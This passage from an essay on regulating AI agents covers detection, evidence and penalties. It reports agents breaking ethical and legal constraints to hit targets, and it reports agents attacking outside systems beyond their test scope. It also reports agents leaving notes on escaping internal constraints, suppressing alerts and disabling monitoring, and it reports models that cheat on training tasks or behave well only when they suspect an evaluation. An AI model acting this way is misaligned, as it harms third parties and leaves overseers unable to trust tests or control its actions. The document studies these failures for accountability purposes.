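Ordinary business pressure can make models break rules. In December 2025, Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues published 40 scenarios in which an agent has to reach a performance target and can do so more easily by violating an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Of the twelve models they tested, the best violated constraints in 1.3% of cases and the worst in 71.4%, and nine fell between 30% and 50%. The worst, Gemini 3 Pro, was also one of the most capable, so a better understanding of the rules evidently doesn't guarantee obedience. When the researchers later asked the models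 to assess their own actions, many described them as unethical.

The Hugging Face agent that called the attack "outside intended scope" and carried on fits this pattern. A written order to stay inside the test environment might have stopped some of the agents that joined in. But an agent that could explain away a limit it had recognised for itself might have done the same with a written one.

### Training on rules and training on reasons

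If an instruction is too weak, developers can train the prohibition into the model. They then have to choose between a list of things the model must not do and a broader account of how to behave and why. Anthropic discusses this choice in its constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training.

According to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, rules are predictable, make violations easy to identify, and make it harder for a user to talk the model into something bad. But they don't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore generally prefers to cultivate judgement and to explain the rules it does impose. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, and tells Claude to obey them however persuasive the argument for an exception seems.

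This is the debate about rules and standards. Kaplow argued that standards are expensive to apply in each case, but a model can apply one in seconds, though its judgement may still be wrong. Lawfare describes research finding that jurors deciding whether someone was careless give far more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness, and that language models do the same. An agent told to take "reasonable" care might therefore copy whatever the rest of its industry does. Learned Hand rejected that excuse in the tugboat case.

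Anthropic also prefers judgement to rules for a reason that has no close equivalent in law, which is that training a model on a narrow rule may teach it something broader about itself. The constitution's example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. Training Claude to do this even when it doesn't help the person might teach it that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. Betley's experiment with insecure code makes this worry plausible.

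In one experiment, an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on programming exercises also engaged in deception and sabotage elsewhere. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the deception and sabotage disappeared. When the instructions strictly forbade cheating, the wider misbehaviour got worse. A likely explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating despite a ban learns that it is a system that breaks rules. If so, a prohibition that training fails to enforce can do more harm than no prohibition.

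There is less evidence on whether reasons work better than lists. In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained some models on specific written principles and others on a single one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised well from the single principle and stopped expressing a desire for power or self-preservation, although no rule mentioned either. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular harms. The researchers judged conversational models by what they said, so the result may not carry over to agents with a profit target. It still favours the combination Anthropic chose, which resembles Braithwaite's plan for tax law.

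### The system as audience

One advantage of addressing a ban to the AI system is that the ban doesn't have to anticipate the exact behaviour. A manager who tells a capable agent that no tenant may go without heating doesn't need to mention valves. The agent can recognise that the ban rules out a method of saving energy that nobody had thought of, and it can do so before the tenant gets cold, whereas a court would apply the ban months later. Premise 1, that a ban covers only what it describes, is therefore a weaker obstacle when the system can interpret the ban sensibly before it acts.

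The ban still reaches only systems that someone has chosen to give it to. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to tell their pricing agents not to collude, and that a regulator could hardly verify every seller's instructions. People who download an open-weight model can train the prohibitions out of it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest ways to put pressure on such users, such as government agents that refuse to deal with any agent not certified as law-following, or chips that won't run uncertified agents. These measures would take years to build and would give whoever controls the certificates a great deal of power.

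Harm that results from a combination of lawful acts also remains difficult to prevent. *Institutional AI* cites work by Ko and colleagues (2025) on agents whose disclosures are each innocent but together reveal what a policy protects. One hospital agent might release the ages of patients in a study and another their postcodes. A third party could then identify a patient, even though each agent had obeyed a ban on naming patients. To prevent the harm, an agent would have to know what the others had released, and a sentence in its own instructions can't give it that information.

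An instruction also doesn't make anyone responsible when the agent disobeys. It is probably most useful legally as one of the precautions expected of a company. Telling an agent what it must not do takes almost no effort, so a developer that failed to do so would have trouble showing that its safeguards were reasonable, as Hawley and Murphy's bill would require. Relying on the instruction alone would also be hard to defend, because researchers have observed models dividing the market after being given a ban on collusion.

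## Detecting, proving and punishing a breach

A developer can face consequences for an agent's disobedience only if someone notices what the agent did, traces it to the developer and proves it. A court or regulator must then impose a sanction large enough to matter. Premise 4 is that emergent behaviour often escapes this process. The Hugging Face case reached a court in four months, but there were difficulties at nearly every step.

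### Who notices

OpenAI established that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the attack and reported it to the FBI, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general sent to OpenAI in August. Hugging Face is a technology company with good tools for reading its own logs, but two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. Victims are even less likely to notice a small harm, such as a pricing program adding three cents to the price of a litre of petrol.

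The developer is better placed to notice a breach. The letter, citing press reports, says that one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had become disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. People alone could hardly monitor the tens of thousands of agents running.

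A developer may also prefer not to monitor its system. Reed and colleagues point out that better monitoring produces better evidence against the firm, and that one finding can cause problems under several laws at once. If a bank finds that its lending software is biased, it may have to answer to its financial regulator, the data protection authority and whoever enforces the EU AI Act.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a breach with a $10 million penalty:

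| | Chance that the regulator finds out about a breach | Expected penalty per year |
|---|---|---|
| Little monitoring | 20% | 10% × 20% × $10 million = $200,000 |
| Close monitoring, with records the regulator can obtain | 90% | 10% × 90% × $10 million = $900,000 |

Close monitoring lowers the firm's expected penalty only if it also prevents more than about 78% of breaches. That is a high threshold for a system that may detect a breach only after the harm has occurred.

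The most direct remedy is to penalise the lack of monitoring, which a regulator can check before any agent misbehaves. In this example, the expected penalty for not monitoring would need to exceed $700,000 a year plus the cost of monitoring. California's lawsuit includes a similar complaint. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for.

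Regulators can also encourage people to report their own breaches by waiving the penalty. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and other aviation staff. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days normally escapes the penalty, and NASA removes names before sharing the reports with the aviation regulator. It has received about two million reports. Nobody can say how many accidents the reports prevented, because much else in aviation changed over the same period, but people clearly report more when they don't expect to be punished for it. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes, and a scheme for AI developers would probably need a similar limit.

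Employees can also expose breaches. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI protect staff who report unlawful or harmful activities. Paying whistleblowers may expose more breaches than protecting them does. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of cases in health care and 14% in other industries. In health care, whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, which may explain some of this large gap.

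### What OpenAI disclosed

Once a regulator knows about one incident, it has to find out whether there were others. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators that there had been more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The undisclosed incidents may have been the minor ones, but only OpenAI's records can show whether they were. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI has handed over enough of those records.

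California served an investigative subpoena on September 30. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office to share information and would continue to do so, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

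The state sued 47 days after serving that subpoena. Responding to a large document request often takes longer than that, so a slow response alone would prove little. The alleged refusal to describe every incident is more serious, because outsiders cannot count incidents that never left OpenAI's network. A judge can now order OpenAI to produce the records and can keep sensitive parts confidential.

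Confidentiality would also answer much of the industry's usual objection to disclosure. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The trade-secrets argument is much stronger against publication than against a private report to a regulator.

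Audit access can reveal more than a request for documents. In six days at OpenAI, METR's investigators read enough transcripts to reach a conclusion about the agents' motive that differed from OpenAI's published one. This is only one case, and a company that admits investigators voluntarily can decide what they see. A legal right of access would remove that control, though investigators would still have to know what to ask for.

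### Repeating what the agents did

A court may want to know whether an agent would do the same thing again. Reed and colleagues conclude that a single breach gives little insight into how the same service will behave in future, because a generative model's precise response is unpredictable and cannot be reproduced.

This is right about exact outputs but too pessimistic about tendencies. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attempted a supply-chain attack against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack compromises software that other people rely on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how the institute rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran the model again. The model frequently attacked,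 and often reasoned as it had in the original incident. Models from other companies gave similar results.

Rare behaviour takes more runs to reproduce. If an agent misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

number of runs = log(0.05) ÷ log(0.999) ≈ 3,000

A regulator could rerun a chatbot conversation 3,000 times. Fully repeating the Hugging Face attack even once would be a large undertaking, because it depended on hundreds of agents, an improvised message board and a faulty test. Investigators of that attack therefore have to rely mainly on the records of what happened.

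They also need the version of the model that caused the harm. Developers update their models constantly, often to correct the behaviour at issue, so a victim who sues a year later may find that this version no longer exists. In their August letter, the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the unreleased model, along with ten other categories of evidence. They warned that a court could punish the company for failing to do so.

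That threat has limits, because a company generally has no duty to keep evidence until it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of it. The plaintiff therefore has to prove intent again, this time for the deletion. A standing duty to keep logs and a copy of each model version for a fixed period would avoid the problem. The EU AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but many agents are not high-risk, and the logged events can't be rerun without the model.

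The Hugging Face case is also the best evidence that logs can show how a breach happened, since both Hugging Face and METR reconstructed most of the attack from them. But agents inside OpenAI have suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Logs are reliable evidence only if the developer stores them where its agents cannot alter them.

### What an agent's reasoning proves

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may be unreliable evidence of what an agent knew or intended. Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of its reasoning "has no necessary connection with the truth". The best-known example of such written reasoning in the Hugging Face case comes from an agent that called the attack "outside intended scope".

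In AISI's investigation, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A defence lawyer could quote the reasoning and a prosecutor could quote the answer, but neither statement is necessarily an accurate account of what caused the attack.

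Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model wrote that it believed nothing was real. Courts could do the same, and still use an agent's recorded reasoning to show what warnings the company had available, since staff could have read it whether or not it was sincere. Changes in the agent's behaviour when investigators vary the circumstances are better evidence of its reasons than the recorded reasoning is. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention relies on the same kind of comparison.

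### Tests that models recognise

A regulator that tests models before anything goes wrong has a different problem, which is that models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence of compliance than it looks if unsafe models behave well whenever they suspect they are being tested. Suppose 100 models take a test, and the 50 that are safe in ordinary use all pass. If each unsafe model has an 80% chance of failing, about 10 of them also pass, so 83% of the models that pass are safe. Now suppose the unsafe models suspect a test 96% of the time and behave well when they do. Their chance of failing drops to 4% × 80% = 3.2%, so about 48 of the 50 pass. A model that passes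 then has only a 51% chance of being safe, compared with 50% before the test.

This is the worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may behave no differently. A failed test is also still informative if it resembles a situation that could really arise. But evaluators cannot solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions its suspicion, because a model may not mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

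Records of ordinary use are the best available substitute for tests, since a model is then less likely to behave as if it were being tested. The regret audit for pricing programs already relies on such records, using the prices customers actually faced. But records come too late for behaviour that must not happen even once.

### When nobody has the whole picture

Even a regulator with perfect records of an agent's behaviour may struggle to decide who was at fault, because the companies that train, adapt and use a model each know only some of the relevant facts. Reed and colleagues add that these companies often keep what they know confidential, and that some risks arise only when their choices combine.

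In the case of the tenant's heating, the model's developer might have known that its models pursue numerical targets too single-mindedly. The company that built the energy agent might have removed a step in which the agent asked for confirmation. The landlord knew that someone lived upstairs. Each could say its decision was reasonable given what it knew, and the tenant would have to find out what all three knew.

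Contracts can solve part of this problem. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource important work to ensure that their suppliers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and give it access to data. Reed and colleagues say this led suppliers to offer contracts designed for financial firms. But they expect AI companies to resist making similar promises about agents, because the main risk is so unpredictable. A small landlord would also have far less bargaining power than a bank.

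Courts can instead shift the burden of proof. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and could not say which of several doctors and nurses had caused it. California's Supreme Court held that everyone who had been in charge of him could be called on to explain what had happened. At the later trial they testified that they had seen nothing unusual, but the judge still found them liable.

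This remedy is powerful and may be unfair to a defendant who did nothing wrong and has nothing to reveal. It suits companies that worked together on one product better than it suits unrelated parties whose software happened to interact. The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a similar effect through its presumptions about defects and causation, but it is too new for anyone to know how courts will use them.

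### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the probability that regulators detect and prove the breach, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from the breach. If regulators notice half of all breaches and prove half of those, the probability is 25%. If a developer would save $20 million by skipping better containment, the penalty has to exceed $20 million ÷ 25% = $80 million.

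California's Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
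| Each action in the attacker's log | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| Each person who received a misleading statement | 1 million (invented) | $2.5 billion |

The statute doesn't define a violation, so courts decide what is reasonable for each kind of case. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), which concerned door-to-door sales of encyclopaedias, California's Supreme Court counted the people to whom the sellers had made false statements, however many falsehoods each person heard. By analogy, the 17,000 actions against Hugging Face look like many wrongs against one victim, and a strict count of victims would make them a single violation, with a penalty of $2,500. Nobody at OpenAI made 17,000 decisions, either. The law therefore gives much better support to the count of 80 than to 17,000, though even the lower count assumes the state can show that OpenAI acted unlawfully each time it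 lost control.

The claim that OpenAI misled the public could lead to far larger penalties. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. If a court counted one violation for each person who received OpenAI's assurances about safe testing, the total could be very large, although judges must also consider the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's wealth. The largest penalty might then be for OpenAI's statements about its tests rather than for its agents' behaviour.

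A penalty of $200,000 per defendant is a tiny fraction of the $80 million needed in the example. Even at $42.5 million per defendant, both defendants' penalties combined would barely reach that amount. Making a company surrender its profits, which California also requests, cannot deter by itself when detection is uncertain, because a company with a 25% chance of losing its gain still keeps three-quarters of it on average. The profit from an internal test is also hard to determine.

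Lawmakers can avoid counting violations by tying fines to a company's size. Under the EU AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models with $50 billion of turnover risks a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which would deter it in this example even if the chance of paying were only 2%. Lawmakers can also set fines by the day. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, one violation would have to last 320 days to cost $80 million, but a daily fine gives a company a reason to fix a fault quickly.

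A breach can have consequences beyond fines. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September without a court order, and a developer that loses its customers' trust may lose far more than any regulator could take from it. These consequences depend on the public finding out, so companies still have a reason not to disclose incidents.

### Orders that change the system

A fine on the company leaves a dangerous system running and cannot deter the system itself. Courts and regulators can instead order the company to stop running it, delete the model or accept outside supervision.

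An order to stop works fastest. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. OpenAI could refuse, whereas a company that defies a court order risks further penalties for contempt. But developers need these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, and a developer banned from running them might release models whose abilities it had never measured. An order that allowed testing only in an environment disconnected from the internet would preserve more of that information.

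A more drastic remedy is to order the company to delete the model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The company had to delete the models as well as the pictures. Deletion made sense there because the company had built the models from data it should not have used this way. Emergent misbehaviour usually cannot be traced to a set of forbidden data, and retraining may correct it, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Deleting a model also does not remove copies that others have downloaded, or later models trained on its outputs. It would destroy the best evidence for other victims unless the court kept a sealed copy.

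An independent monitor seems better suited to behaviour that nobody can specify in advance, because the monitor can respond to whatever happens. RealPage has to accept one under its settlement, and Volkswagen had one for three years after its emissions fraud. In 2020 Volkswagen's monitor certified that the company had a compliance programme designed to prevent and detect such offences. The certification is evidence of better procedures, but it doesn't show how the company would have behaved without a monitor. A monitor at an AI developer would need to see tests while they ran and have the authority to halt them, since a report six months later would not have helped Hugging Face.

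### Whether regulators can keep up

All these remedies need people who understand the systems. The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days earlier, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

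Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mills gives the date as September 1 and says that more than 30 companies received requests. The evaluation unit has about one member for each of those companies, while OpenAI alone had launched tens of thousands of agents in a single evaluation.

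The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. But lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The companies can obviously argue that it does not, because the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised the enforcement as inadequate.

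The Article 5 prohibitions also remain largely untested, since four months of enforcement is little time to investigate and decide a contested case. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has so far asked questions about general-purpose models but issued no fines.

American states have responded by sharing the work. After signing the joint letter, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a separate subpoena to OpenAI on August 24, about five weeks before California's. Several states can put more pressure on a company than one can, but extra lawyers don't make up for a lack of engineers, and the states may each request the same documents.

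AISI's technical staff can rebuild an incident and rerun a model, which few regulators can do, but AISI is a research organisation and cannot fine anyone. Its own incident is a warning for regulators that plan to test dangerous models themselves. A state running such tests needs the same containment it demands of companies, and it may have to investigate itself when that containment fails.

Reed and colleagues would give supervisors live access to logs and test results, instead of reports about the past, and the power to suspend a system. They think this is only practical if regulators automate it, and they cite a recommendation that the FCA develop AI agents for supervision. Automated supervisors could at least read as fast as agents write. But they might miss the same things as the models they watch, particularly if they run on the same models, and METR's experience with unreliable AI tools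 suggests that people would still have to check their findings. A regulator with 36 staff could do that for a sample of the most serious alerts, if companies had to keep the logs and hand them over.
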